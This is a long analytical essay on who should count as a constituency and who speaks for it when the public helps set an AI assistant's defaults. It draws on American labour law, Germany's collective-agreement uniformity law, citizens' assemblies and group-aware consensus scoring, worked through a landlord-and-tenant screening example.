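### Who would play the Board's part

In their public-input exercises, Anthropic and OpenAI both chose the constituency and decided whether it was suitable. No outside group had a right to propose a different one. This is like letting an employer define a bargaining unit and then rule on objections to it. A developer might sincerely believe that a wider public would be fairer than a group of tenants, but it would also know which group was likely to cause it less trouble.

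A government agency could be more independent of the developer. It could hear evidence, order the developer to produce records of who uses its model, and answer to the courts. But the Board's changes of 2017 and 2022 both came by 3–2 votes after a new president's appointees had joined. A similar agency for AI might change who counted every few years, even if the people affected by the model stayed the same. It would also have trouble protecting the nurse who applies for a flat from abroad, because she lives outside its country and can't vote for the government that appoints its members.

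A private panel could take petitions from several countries. The developer would have to agree in advance to accept the panel's decisions and give it the records it needed. If the developer paid the panel and could replace its members, the panel would have a reason to favour the groups the developer preferred. A foundation or several developers together could pay for the panel instead, but neither arrangement would force an unwilling developer to take part.

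Any such body should choose its test before it sees the proposals. Otherwise, it could work out which test would produce which default, as in the rental example. The Board does not always follow this practice. In 2022, it applied the restored test to cases already under way, including the ironworkers' two-year-old petition.

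## People who belong to several groups at once

In the rental example, 40 people are landlords of one home and tenants of another, so they belong to both groups. If the groups hold separate ballots, somebody has to decide how many votes each of the 40 gets. Somebody also has to decide what the assistant should do if landlords settle on one rule and tenants on another, a problem that would remain even if nobody belonged to both groups. American labour law has several ways of handling overlapping membership, and Germany has a law for conflicting agreements.

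### Two jobs, two votes

An American bargaining unit is made up of jobs, so someone with two jobs at one company can belong to two units. The NLRB's *KCAL-TV* (2000) concerned a woman at a Los Angeles television station who spent about 60% of her time as an associate producer on weekdays and 40% producing weekend shows. In September 1999 she voted in a union election for the newsroom staff. Six weeks later the same union held an election among the station's show producers and led 3 to 2, with only her challenged ballot left to count. If she had voted against the union, the election would have been tied and the union would have lost.

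The station objected that a second vote gave her too much influence. The Board answered that she had one vote in each unit, the same as everyone else there. People who work part-time for two companies can vote at both, and the Board saw no reason to treat someone differently for splitting her time within one company. The station also warned that two contracts might give her different pay and holidays, and that it would often be unclear which one applied. The hearing officer replied that her two jobs were distinct, and that such differences were no reason to exclude someone who did enough of a unit's work.

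The Board did not try to define every case in which an employee may vote twice. Earlier decisions had also barred two unions from representing the same people for the same work.

By analogy, a person who is both landlord and tenant could vote with landlords on how an assistant writes adverts for flats, and with tenants on how it explains an eviction notice. But the screening default is a single decision, so if organisers added the two groups' ballots together, each of the 40 would vote twice on it, and the station's objection would be right.

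### Letting a group choose where it belongs

The Board sometimes asks employees which unit they want. Professional employees can share a unit with other staff only if most of the professionals agree, so they vote on both whether to share the unit and whether they want the union. If a majority votes to share, the Board counts their union votes with everyone else's. Otherwise it counts them separately.

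One group's vote on whether to share a bargaining unit can decide whether another group gets a union. Suppose 30 technicians favour a union by 18 to 12, and 10 engineers oppose it by 8 to 2. If the groups are counted separately, the technicians get a union and the engineers don't. If the engineers vote to share a unit with the technicians, the combined count is 20 to 20 and nobody gets a union. Engineers who oppose the union therefore have a reason to vote for sharing the unit.

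A Globe election gives other groups a similar choice. It is named after a 1937 case at a metal-stamping company, in which the Board thought that either one unit for the whole plant or separate units for some of the crafts would be appropriate, so it let the craft workers decide. In an Armour-Globe election, employees without a union vote on whether to join an existing unit. They must form a distinct group and share a community of interest with the unit's members, who don't vote on whether to admit them.

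Such a vote requires a clear record of who is already in the unit. In *New World Communications of Detroit, Inc* (April 2026), the NLRB dismissed a union's petition to add news producers to its unit at a Detroit television station. The record did not clearly show who belonged to the unit, and there was too little evidence that the producers shared a community of interest with it. The NLRB left the union free to try again. A developer that consulted "tenants" without recording who they were would have the same problem when student renters asked to join them.

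Leaving a unit is usually harder than joining one. Since its 1966 decision in Mallinckrodt Chemical Works, the Board has considered six things when a craft wants to break away from a larger unit, which lawyers call craft severance:

- whether its members are skilled craft workers, or a distinct department in a trade that traditionally has its own unions;
- whether bargaining at the plant has been stable, and whether a split would disrupt it;
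- whether the group has kept a separate identity inside the larger unit;
- how the rest of the industry bargains;
- how closely the group's work is tied to the plant's production; and
- whether the new union has experience with that craft.

In Mallinckrodt itself, the Board refused to let a group of instrument mechanics leave. The test protects settled arrangements, but this somewhat disadvantages small groups that have done badly under them. Student renters who joined a tenants' group might find years later that they couldn't leave because the group had a long record of stable bargaining.

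All these votes give people some control over their own classification. But the Board still decides who belongs to the group that votes.

### Counting the 40 landlord-tenants

If landlords and tenants hold separate ballots, landlords cast 100 votes and tenants cast 600. That makes 700 votes from 660 people, because 40 people are both landlords and tenants and vote twice. Organisers could avoid the extra 40 votes by giving each of these people half a vote in each group. Landlords would then have 60 + 20 = 80 votes and tenants 560 + 20 = 580. Or organisers could make each of the 40 choose one group, which would give landlords between 60 and 100 votes and tenants between 560 and 600.

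If the organisers add up the two groups' votes, the narrower default wins easily under every rule. The rule matters more if each group has a guaranteed share of the decision, which landlords would probably demand because they would lose any joint vote. Suppose each group has half the say, so the default with the higher average of the two groups' percentages wins. As before, the 40 divide evenly between the two defaults.

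| Rule for the 40 | Landlords' votes | Tenants' votes | Average support for the fuller default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote in each group | 100 | 600 | 41.7% |
| Half a vote in each group | 80 | 580 | 44.6% |
| Choose one group | 60 to 100 | 560 to 600 | 39.2% to 51.7% |

Making people choose one group can change the winner. If all 40 register as tenants, all 60 remaining landlords support the fuller default, as do 20 of the 600 tenants. The average of 100% and 3.3% is 51.7%, so the fuller default wins. If all 40 register as landlords, support for it falls to 80% among landlords and zero among tenants, and it loses with an average of 40%. The average is lowest, at 39.2%, when the 20 who want the narrower default register as landlords and the other 20 register as tenants.

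A Globe election among the 40 would send all of them to the same group. Those who wanted the fuller default should vote to join the tenants, because this would remove 20 opponents from the landlords' ballot, where each vote counts for more. Because the 40 are evenly split, one tactical or mistaken vote could decide the default for everyone.

If people get a full vote in every group they belong to, they gain influence by joining more groups. When each group has half the say, a landlord who also rents has seven times as much influence as someone who is only a tenant, so a tenant might let out a spare room to qualify as a landlord. Organisers can also gain influence by dividing their supporters into more groups. If people who belong to two groups get half a vote in each, they have a reason to hide a membership, because a landlord who conceals that he also rents gets a full vote among the landlords.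 If people must choose one group, those who can predict how others will register have an advantage.

Half votes seem the best of the three for a single default, because they count each person once and don't require anyone to guess what others will do. Their main weakness is that organisers have to find out about both memberships. If each group decides a separate matter, the rule from KCAL-TV is better.

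### When two agreements conflict

German unions normally bargain for their own members, so two people who do the same job may belong to unions with different agreements. For decades the courts tried to apply only one agreement in each workplace, but the Federal Labour Court gave up that principle in 2010. By then, unions of pilots, hospital doctors and train drivers had stopped bargaining jointly with larger unions (Lesch 2025, *Zehn Jahre Tarifeinheitsgesetz*). Because their members held key positions, these unions had unusual leverage when they went on strike.

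The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Tarifeinheit* (2015) brought the principle back in a new form. Where two unions' agreements overlap in one establishment and differ in content, the agreement of the union with more members there prevails. An establishment is roughly a workplace, so one company may have many. The government argued that employees in key positions would otherwise bargain for themselves and leave their colleagues with less power. The smaller union can still present its demands to the employer and can adopt the larger union's agreement so that its members still have one.

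Several unions complained to Germany's highest court that the law violated their freedom of association. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *judgment of the First Senate of 11 July 2017* (2017), accepted that it did them serious harm. The law can take away what a union has won for its members, and an employer may not take a union seriously if its agreement will probably never apply. The court nevertheless upheld most of the law, because parliament may regulate how unions compete in order to make bargaining fair. It added or confirmed several protections:

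- The larger union's agreement prevails only if that union has "seriously and effectively considered" the interests of the occupations whose agreement it displaces.
- Employees keep long-term benefits that they have planned their lives around, such as pension contributions and job guarantees.
- The smaller union may still strike for an agreement of its own.
- The employer and the unions can set the majority rule aside if all of them agree.

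Parliament wrote the first of these into law, effective 2019. Both agreements apply if the larger union has not seriously considered the smaller group's interests.

Two judges dissented, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Act on Uniformity of Collective Agreements is for the most part compatible* (2017). They thought displacing an agreement was too severe, and saw little evidence that competing agreements had caused much harm. They were also dissatisfied with letting a union adopt its rival's agreement, in which they saw a "dangerous tendency to consider the interests of employees to be uniform".

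The German law counts union members, not everyone with the same interest, so a similar rule for the screening default could favour the 100 landlords over the 600 tenants. If a landlords' association signed up 90 landlords and a tenants' union signed up only 60 tenants, the landlords' rule would prevail. The landlords would have to show that they had considered the tenants, perhaps by requiring the assistant to ignore gaps in employment and to give reasons for each low ranking. If they failed, the German remedy of applying both agreements would not work for a single default. A process for AI would need another remedy, such as keeping the old default until the larger group had dealt with the smaller one's objections.

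### How the majority rule worked on the railways

Lesch finds the law's record mixed. No significant new unions have appeared since 2015, which he credits to the majority rule, but rival unions have not started to bargain together as parliament had hoped. In hospitals, the doctors' union and ver.di, a large union for service workers, decided in 2017 that both their collective agreements should apply. At Deutsche Bahn, the national railway company, EVG represents many kinds of railway workers, and GDL began as a union for train drivers. The two compete for majorities in more than 300 establishments, which Lesch thinks has made their pay negotiations more hostile. The need for a majority may also encourage unions to look after more occupations, though he knows of no data on whether it has.

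A dispute at Saarbahn, which runs trams in Saarbrücken, shows how the rule changes what a union wants. GDL had deliberately organised only train drivers there. The employer then presented a notary's count that gave ver.di the majority. In *Statement der GDL zum vermeintlichen Mehrheitsnachweis der ver.di bei der Saarbahn*, GDL's chairman Reiß (2026) responded that his union would now recruit more widely, and thanked the employer for revealing how many members GDL had to beat. He also argued that the employer had counted on the wrong date. This is one side's account, but it is clear enough that a small group with a special interest has an incentive to protect its agreement by recruiting people who do not share that interest.

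Counting members is difficult because employees may not want their employer to know which union they belong to. Deutsche Bahn at first estimated the union majorities from works council elections, employees' declarations, a notary's count with EVG, and the views of local managers. GDL challenged the result for an establishment in Munich. In *4 AZR 56/24* (2025), the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) told a lower court to reconsider whether the company should stop applying EVG's agreements to GDL's members there.

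Under a procedure that Deutsche Bahn and EVG agreed in 2026, a notary compares the employer's list of staff with each union's list of members and reports which union has more. EVG's *Gerechte Teilabbedingung des TEG* (2026) explains that, because the company had supplied faulty lists in the past, union representatives can check the employer's list at the notary's office but cannot take copies. A similar procedure could determine which of two groups had more members among an assistant's users without showing the developer the members' names.

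The company and the unions have also agreed to partly set aside the majority rule. From January 2027, employees in jobs that both unions cover can choose which union's agreement governs their pay, whichever union has the majority. The choice will extend to more subjects in 2028. In *Teilabbedingung des TEG startet* (2026), GDL told members to declare their choice by 30 September and attach proof of membership, even if they had made a similar declaration years before. According to an earlier GDL notice (2026), anyone who wanted GDL's agreement for 2027 but was not yet a member had to join by the end of August. These deadlines give the payroll office time to prepare and stop people from switching whenever the other agreement looks better.

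### Nationality, religion, language and disability

It is much harder to establish who belongs to many of the groups that care about an AI model's behaviour than to confirm with a railway that someone is a driver, or with a union that he is a member. A person may hold two passports and speak three languages. Someone who grew up Catholic but no longer goes to church might or might not count as Catholic. A person with chronic pain may meet one country's legal definition of disability but not another's, and may not think of herself as disabled.

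Organisers could ask for proof of group membership, but few people would send medical records to an AI company to vote on a default. European data-protection law gives extra protection to information about religion, health and union membership. If organisers believed what people told them, anyone could claim to belong to the group with the most influence. False claims matter less in a survey, where people gain little by lying, than in a vote where each group has a fixed share of the decision.

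The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten groups that a person may or may not belong to produce 1,024 (2^10) combinations. In a sample of 1,000 people, most combinations would have no more than two people, and many would have none. A deaf Muslim woman who speaks Turkish at home might share some concerns with each of four groups and have others that none of them would raise.

Preference datasets simplify people's group memberships. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one that records the choices of 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It sorts them by where they lived, so an Indian citizen living in Paris would count among the people in France. Participants were told to give their own opinions, not their country's. Half of them completed 26 conversations or fewer, but some completed many more. If a developer gave every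 comparison equal weight in training, somebody who completed 260 conversations would have about ten times the influence of somebody who completed 26, so double counting can occur even when nobody belongs to two groups.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) chooses groups separately for each question, using the demographic characteristics that seem relevant, and generates several points of view within each group so that one opinion does not stand for everybody in it. It then compares three ways of combining the groups: ordinary weights, equal weights, and inverse weights, which favour groups that would otherwise count least. On a question about rental applicants, such a method might pick income and age but miss whether someone is a landlord. The people in these groups are also simulated, so they cannot object if they are put in the wrong group.

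Developers also learn little about what a person wants from knowing which groups she belongs to. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) studies when demographic information helps to predict whether people find a text offensive, and cites earlier doubts about its value. In *Beyond demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict how individuals would judge texts. The models improved mainly by learning the habits of particular people, and learned little about how demographic groups relate to judgments. Group membership can still show whom an exercise has left out, but it is a poor reason to assume that a participant speaks for her religion or country, and a worse reason to guess her answers without asking her.

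### One set of defaults or several

A developer could put everyone into one constituency for the whole values document. Each person would have one vote, no matter how many groups they belonged to, and nobody would need to prove their religion or disability. This would put small groups at a disadvantage. For example, sighted people might outvote blind users every time on how the model describes images.

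Separate constituencies for each issue would give blind users more control over those descriptions. They would also bring back the problem of shifting electorates, and two groups' rules might apply to the same answer. Suppose disabled people wanted the assistant to keep health information out of tenant screening, while tenants wanted it to tell landlords about any adaptations an applicant needed. A disabled applicant belongs to both groups. The German majority rule would favour the tenants because there are more of them, even though disabled people have more at stake. The requirement to consider the smaller group's interests would suit this case better. For example, the assistant could mention an adaptation only if the applicant had asked it to.

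In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) think that each group's weight may also need to change between stages of an AI system's development, from the decision to build it at all, through the choice of data and labels, to the choice of training goals. They think these weights should be decided democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers, which would take the choice away from the developer's engineers.

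Different defaults for different groups would avoid many of these conflicts. A blind user could have long descriptions of images while other users had short ones. A Muslim user could have recipes without pork, and a bilingual user could change languages between conversations. Deutsche Bahn's employees will have a similar choice from 2027, but users of an AI system wouldn't need the deadlines or the proof of membership, since nobody else loses if a sighted person asks for long descriptions. A person who belongs to several groups could take one default from each.

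Users should choose for themselves which group's preferences apply to them. If a model guessed a person's religion from her name and changed its answers accordingly, it would often be wrong, and she might never find out. Some users will never open the settings, so the developer would still need a common default for them.

The arrangement fails when an answer affects someone other than the person who chose the default. Landlords would choose the fuller screening help, and tenants' settings would have no effect on it. The developer could instead have the assistant rank only the forms of applicants who had agreed to it. But if nine of the dozen applicants agreed, the landlord might never look at the other three. An applicant who refused would then lose her chance of the flat, so most would agree whether or not they liked the ranking. Landlords and tenants therefore need a common rule for this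 default.

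## Who speaks for a group, and what is owed to its minority

If landlords and tenants need a common rule for screening, someone has to agree to it on behalf of each side, because 600 tenants can't all negotiate with a developer. Tenants could elect a representative, as employees elect a union. Organisers could instead draw a few dozen tenants at random, or an existing tenants' association could offer to speak for everyone. Each kind of representative gets its authority from a different source and owes something different to the tenants who disagree with it.

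### How a union wins the right to speak

Most American unions that go through the Board become representatives by the steps in the NLRB's *Conduct Elections*:

1. The union files a petition and shows that at least 30% of the employees support it. The NLRB set this figure to avoid spending public money on elections that few people want.
2. Officials check that the Board has jurisdiction and that no existing contract or recent election rules out a vote. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *29 USC 159*, allows one valid election per unit in any 12 months.
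3. The employer and the union agree on the unit, the voters, the date and the place. If they can't agree, a regional director holds a hearing and decides.
4. The employees vote, and a majority of the votes cast wins. If two unions compete and no choice gets a majority, the top two go to a run-off.
5. Either side has seven days to object. The Board throws out a result if threats or confusion kept employees from choosing freely.
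6. Otherwise the Board certifies the union, and the employer breaks the law if it refuses to bargain.

An employer can also recognise a union without an election once most employees have signed cards supporting it.

By the end of this process, both sides know whom the union represents and how many people voted for it. A tenants' union that followed the same steps would need signatures from 180 of the 600 tenants before a vote.

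### Counting the people who do not vote

A dispute at Constellation Energy, which runs nuclear power stations, may change the fourth step. In June 2026 a regional director let senior reactor operators and trainees vote on joining a unit that already had a union, according to IBEW Local 15's *NLRB makes Ruling on SRO Organizing* (2026). The union won 87 of the 160 votes, or 54%, but this was four short of a majority of the roughly 180 people eligible to vote.

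Constellation wants the Board to rule that the union lost. Section 9(a) of the Act gives exclusive rights to representatives chosen "by the majority of the employees in a unit", and the company counts employees who didn't vote as part of that unit. The Board has counted only voters since the 1930s. In 1937 the Supreme Court accepted the same reading of a similar railway law, reasoning that people who don't vote accept the decision of those who do. Law360's *New NLRB Challenge May Make Elections Tougher For Unions* connects the challenge to courts' growing doubts about agencies' readings of statutes. The Board had not taken the case by 1 December.

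The Mackinac Center's *Unions should have to win the support of the workers they represent* (2026) supports the company's position. The Center, an advocacy group, counted 6,731 union wins nationwide between 2020 and 2026 and found that 5,111, or 76%, would still have been wins under the stricter rule. It concludes that the change would not upend labour relations. But the count assumes everyone would have behaved the same way under the new rule. Unions would have worked harder to get supporters to vote, and employers who now urge people to vote no could have told them to stay at home.

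Britain has moved the other way. If an employer there refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body. Until April 2026 the committee could accept an application only if at least 10% of the workers in the bargaining unit were union members and a majority were likely to support recognition, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Trade union law changes from April 2026* explains. If the committee then held a ballot, the union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of all workers in the unit. The likely-majority test and the 40% rule ended on 6 April, according to the government's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. The Act also lets ministers cut the membership requirement from 10% to as little as 2%, as Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026) reports.

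Suppose a union with 60 members wants to represent the 600 tenants in the rental example. Its members make up 10% of the tenants, the minimum it needs to apply under the British rule. In the ballot, 150 tenants vote, and 130 of them vote for the union.

| Rule | Votes the union needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States now | 76 of the 150 cast | Wins |
| Constellation's reading | 301 of the 600 tenants | Loses |
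| Britain before April 2026 | A majority of votes cast, and at least 240 in favour | Loses |
| Britain since April 2026 | 76 of the 150 cast | Wins |

Constellation's rule would be much harsher on tenants than on reactor operators. The operators work for one company, and 160 of about 180 voted. Tenants are scattered across a city and may never hear about the ballot, so counting every absent tenant as a no would almost always leave them without a representative. Yet it is uncomfortable for 130 people to commit the other 470. A developer could consult the union based on 130 votes, but ask for a higher turnout before letting it sign an agreement for everyone.

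### Drawing representatives by lot

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members at random, usually adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age and region. The members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the issues and vote on recommendations. Nobody has to campaign, and a tenant who would never join a union has the same chance of selection as an activist.

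Governments have used citizens' assemblies to consider difficult subjects but have kept the final decision. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". He immediately rejected three of the 149 proposals, and the government and parliament weakened many of the others.

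If organisers draw an assembly of 100 people from the 1,000 in the rental example, about 25 should favour the fuller default, and that side has practically no chance of a majority. But a panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including no landlords. Organisers can reserve places for landlords, but they must decide in advance that landlords are a group that counts.

An assembly large enough for one question may be too small for a whole values document. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats representation as a problem of learning from a sample. Each item in the sample is one person's opinion on one issue. For yes/no issues, Qiu proves that the sample is reliable if its size is at least

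(c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant, ε is the largest acceptable gap between support in the sample and support in the population, and δ is the acceptable risk of a larger gap. V measures how flexible the available policies are. It is the largest number of issues on which some available policy could give every possible combination of answers.

If the developer offers only two complete packages of rules, V is small and few opinions are enough. If it can set a hundred defaults independently, V is at least 100, and the combination that a small sample seems to favour may suit only the people in it. Halving ε requires at least four times as many opinions. A developer cannot use the formula to calculate how many people to invite, because Qiu leaves c unspecified. The formula also assumes that people are drawn at random, but many people refuse invitations to real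 assemblies.

The theorem also doesn't cover people who change their minds. Tenants who have spent four weekends learning about screening may disagree with the tenants they were selected to resemble. Supporters regard this as the main benefit of assemblies, since the members' opinion is better informed. But the other tenants haven't learned the same things and may not accept the result. They can't vote the members out, and the assembly usually disbands after its report, leaving nobody to check what the developer does next.

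### Organisations that already speak for people

An established tenants' association keeps operating, may have handled hundreds of refused applications, and has staff who can learn how a values document works. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, other civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public in technical decisions that most people lack the expertise to make.

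It is hard to know whether tenants want the association to speak for them. American labour law is strict about the same question for unions. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that a Texas clothing company had acted unlawfully by recognising a union as the representative of all its workers when only a minority supported it. The company and the union had both honestly believed that the union had a majority, but the Court held that recognition gave the union a "deceptive cloak of authority" that could help it recruit the other workers.

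In July, the D.C. Circuit (2026) struck down a related rule, the Board's "successor bar", in a case about a hospital in Puerto Rico. The rule was meant to keep labor relations stable when a business changed owners. It required the new owner to bargain with the existing union for up to a year, even if most employees no longer supported the union. Seyfarth explains that the court relied on the statute's majority requirement and the 1961 decision, and that one judge dissented.

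A developer that announced one friendly charity as "the voice of tenants" would make it appear to have authority that tenants never gave it. The developer could instead consult several associations, publish how many members each has and how each chose its position, and treat none of them as the sole representative. That would be enough if the associations were only giving advice. An association that signed an agreement governing all tenants would need something like a ballot, repeated from time to time because the tenants change often.

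### A panel that the company sets up

Developers have so far mostly recruited their own participants. Many employers did something similar in the 1920s and 1930s, setting up employee committees partly to keep independent unions out. Congress responded with section 8(a)(2) of the *National Labor Relations Act*, which forbids an employer to dominate a labour organisation, interfere in running it or support it financially. The Act defines a labour organisation broadly, to include any committee in which employees take part and which exists at least partly for "dealing with" the employer about pay, hours, grievances or working conditions.

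The best-known case concerns Electromation, an Indiana maker of electrical parts with about 200 employees and no union. In early 1989, after 68 of them signed a complaint about a new attendance policy, the company set up five "action committees" on subjects including absenteeism, pay and smoking. Management chose the subjects, limited each employee to one committee, put managers on all of them and paid members for their time. When one committee proposed an attendance bonus, the company's controller rejected it as too expensive, and the committee wrote a cheaper version.

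In 1992 the Board found that these committees were labour organisations and that the company dominated them. The committees counted as dealing with the employer because employees made proposals for management to accept or reject. The Board did not need to find that Electromation was hostile to unions. The company had created the committees, set their purpose and could abolish them, so it controlled both sides of the discussions.

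Section 8(a)(2) protects employees, so it does not apply to a panel of tenants or users, but its test still distinguishes the exercises developers have run from bodies they might set up later. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise and OpenAI's in 2025, individuals voted on statements or ranked answers, and their participation ended there. The Board generally allows suggestion boxes and one-off brainstorming sessions, and both exercises would probably pass too, because neither group put a proposal to the company and waited for a reply.

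A standing "user council" would probably fail if the developer paid for it, chose its members, wrote its questions and answered its recommendations. To pass, it would need to control its own agenda and membership, and have funding that the developer could not withdraw over advice it disliked.

Developers can reasonably reply to this comparison that nobody ran the early exercises as negotiations. Huang and colleagues write that they tried not to claim that their participants "spoke for" particular demographic groups or expressed the will of the American public. They also warn against presenting their method as suitable for deciding how a company is run. It would be strange to condemn researchers for dominating a bargaining partner when they never claimed to have one.

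A strict ban on company committees also has a practical drawback. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, so the ban leaves many workplaces with no committee of any kind. Congress passed a bill to relax it in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed the bill. Users and tenants are even less likely to have an independent body that a company panel could displace. The analogy is stronger when such a body exists. If a developer refused to deal with an elected tenants' union because it already had a tenants' panel, the panel would be displacing the union, as company committees did in the 1930s.

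### Grading how much power a panel has

A panel's independence is of little use if the developer can ignore its advice. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose six "Democracy Levels" in *Democratic AI is Possible* to measure how much of a decision an organisation has handed over. The table applies them to the screening default.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
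| L0 | Nothing | The developer sets the default alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, which the developer interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Writes the decision | The panel drafts the default, which takes effect unless the developer vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The developer must adopt the default if it is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever, say, a letting website adopts the model |
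| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes happen |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at L1, with some hesitation. They note that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released, so the exercise had a small effect outside research. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had committed in advance to a process for accepting or rejecting the results. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also belongs at L1, since the company chose which changes to adopt. One organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation of posts, is at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings are binding, but at L1 when it gives opinions on general policy, which are only advice.

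A higher level is not always better, because a binding vote by badly informed people could be worse than good advice. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can bind itself. They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision has large effects on third parties who can't easily opt out, which describes rental applicants well.

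The levels do little to determine whose preferences count. Ovadya and colleagues treat the "constituent population" as given to a process at the start, along with its task. A developer could therefore reach L3 by binding itself to a vote open only to landlords. It would clearly lose control over who takes part only at L5.

American labour law is, oddly, strictest about the lower middle of this scale. In 2001 the Board allowed committees at a Crown Cork & Seal can factory in Texas because they had real authority over production, safety and discipline, much like a supervisor's. Since they were making management's decisions, they were not dealing with management. By analogy, a company-run panel that decided the default itself (L3) could pass, and so could an opinion poll (L1), but a standing panel that made proposals for the developer to approve would be suspect. This makes some sense, because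 people can easily mistake a panel with no power of its own for an independent representative.

### What an exclusive representative owes

Once employees have chosen a union, it speaks for everyone in the bargaining unit. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), the Supreme Court had to decide what this meant for workers the union wanted to harm. Bester Steele was a Black locomotive fireman in Alabama. The union represented all the railroad's firemen but admitted only white members. In 1941 it got the railroad to agree that Black firemen could hold no more than half the jobs in each class of service, and that white men would fill every vacancy until the Black share fell to that limit. Steele lost a good passenger run to white men with less seniority and had to take harder work for less pay.

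The Court held that a union with the power to bind a minority must represent it "without hostile discrimination, fairly, impartially, and in good faith". The union could still negotiate different terms for different people on relevant grounds, such as seniority or skill, but not on the basis of race. The Court did not require the union to admit Black members, so Steele gained a right to fair treatment but still had no vote in the union.

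*Vaca v. Sipes* (1967) shows how limited this protection is in ordinary disputes. A meatpacking plant in Kansas City dismissed Benjamin Owens because of his high blood pressure, although his own doctor thought he was fit for work. His union pursued his grievance through several stages and paid for another medical examination. When the result went against him, the union refused to take the case to arbitration. A jury awarded Owens damages, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict, holding that a union breaches its duty only if its conduct is "arbitrary, discriminatory, or in bad faith". A union may not ignore a good grievance or handle it carelessly, but it may drop one it honestly judges to be weak, even if a jury would disagree.

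Employees who distrust their union can't simply bypass it. In 1968, several employees of the Emporium department store in San Francisco complained that the company discriminated by race in promotions. The union agreed and began to pursue the complaint through the contract's grievance procedure. Some employees thought this was too slow and would help only individuals. They demanded to meet the company's president, then picketed the store and called for a boycott, and the company dismissed two of them.

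In *Emporium Capwell* (1975), the Court held that the Act did not protect the picketing, because the employees were trying to bargain separately. Justice Marshall, who had spent much of his career fighting segregation in court, wrote in the Court's opinion that separate bargaining by each minority could set groups of workers against one another and let the employer choose between their demands. Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, thought the decision made the employees prisoners of their union.

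Suppose the tenants' union now agrees to a default under which the assistant ignores gaps in employment but marks down applicants with no rental history. This suits most of the 600 tenants and hurts 50 students. Under *Steele* and *Vaca*, the union could make that trade if it had considered the students and had a reason, perhaps that landlords would otherwise reject the agreement. It could not do so out of dislike for students. The union would owe the students an honest hearing, and they might get nothing else.

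Under the *Emporium* rule, the students also could not negotiate a separate default with the developer. That restriction makes sense, since the assistant can follow only one default. Punishing students for telling the developer or the newspapers that the agreement was unfair would be harder to justify. A process for AI could give the union the sole right to sign for tenants without making it the only group the developer listens to. The students would also need somewhere to take a complaint against the union. Steele could turn to the federal courts, but nobody has an obvious duty to hear a tenant who says her representative ignored her.

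### Speaking only for members

A union could avoid these duties to outsiders by bargaining only for its members. American employers may agree to such contracts if no majority union exists, and the Supreme Court let some stand in 1938. The law professor Charles Morris argued in *The Blue Eagle at Work* (2005) that employers must bargain with these minority unions if asked. The Board's General Counsel rejected the argument in a 2006 case, and employers remain free to refuse.

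Members-only bargaining suits small groups that would lose every election. A union represents only people who consent, and dissatisfied members can leave. The union of 60 tenants could negotiate without waiting for a majority of 600. But an employer can ignore a small union, or give a better deal to a rival that asks for less.

It can work for promises that a developer can keep for some people and not others. For example, the developer might promise to explain to any member of the tenants' union how its assistant treated her application, if the landlord used a service that kept records. It cannot work for the default itself, because a landlord might ignore members whose applications the assistant left unranked.

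### A score for agreement across groups

Another way to protect minorities is to build the protection into the count. Group-aware consensus, which Anthropic's 2023 exercise used to choose its principles, multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in each opinion group:

score of a statement = (rate of agreement in group 1) × (rate in group 2) × … and so on for every group.

A statement scores 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group rejects it unanimously, no matter how popular it is in the others. Suppose 1,000 people form two opinion groups, of 600 and 400, and vote on two rules.

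| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the group of 600 | 95% | 70% |
| Agreement in the group of 400 | 40% | 70% |
| Agreement among all 1,000 | 73% | 70% |
| Score with two groups | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| Score if the 600 split into two groups of 300 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.361 | 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.343 |

Rule A wins by headcount, with 730 supporters to 700, but rule B gets the higher score because most of the smaller group dislikes A. If the software splits the larger group in half and both halves vote as before, A gets the higher score, because the multiplication now counts the larger group's opinion twice and the smaller group's only once.

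Polis, the voting platform, forms these groups by placing people on a two-dimensional map according to their votes on all the statements, then dividing them with a standard clustering method. This prevents an organiser from simply declaring that landlords are one group and tenants two. But the map depends on which statements are submitted. Someone who submitted a series of statements on which the 600 disagreed among themselves might cause the software to split them, and so change the result on an unrelated rule.

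The more groups there are, the harder it is for a statement to pass. Huang and colleagues report an average score of 0.64 and a cut-off of 0.723 in the Anthropic exercise. To reach that cut-off, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each group if there are two groups, and about 90% if there are three. Neither rule in the example would have got into the constitution.

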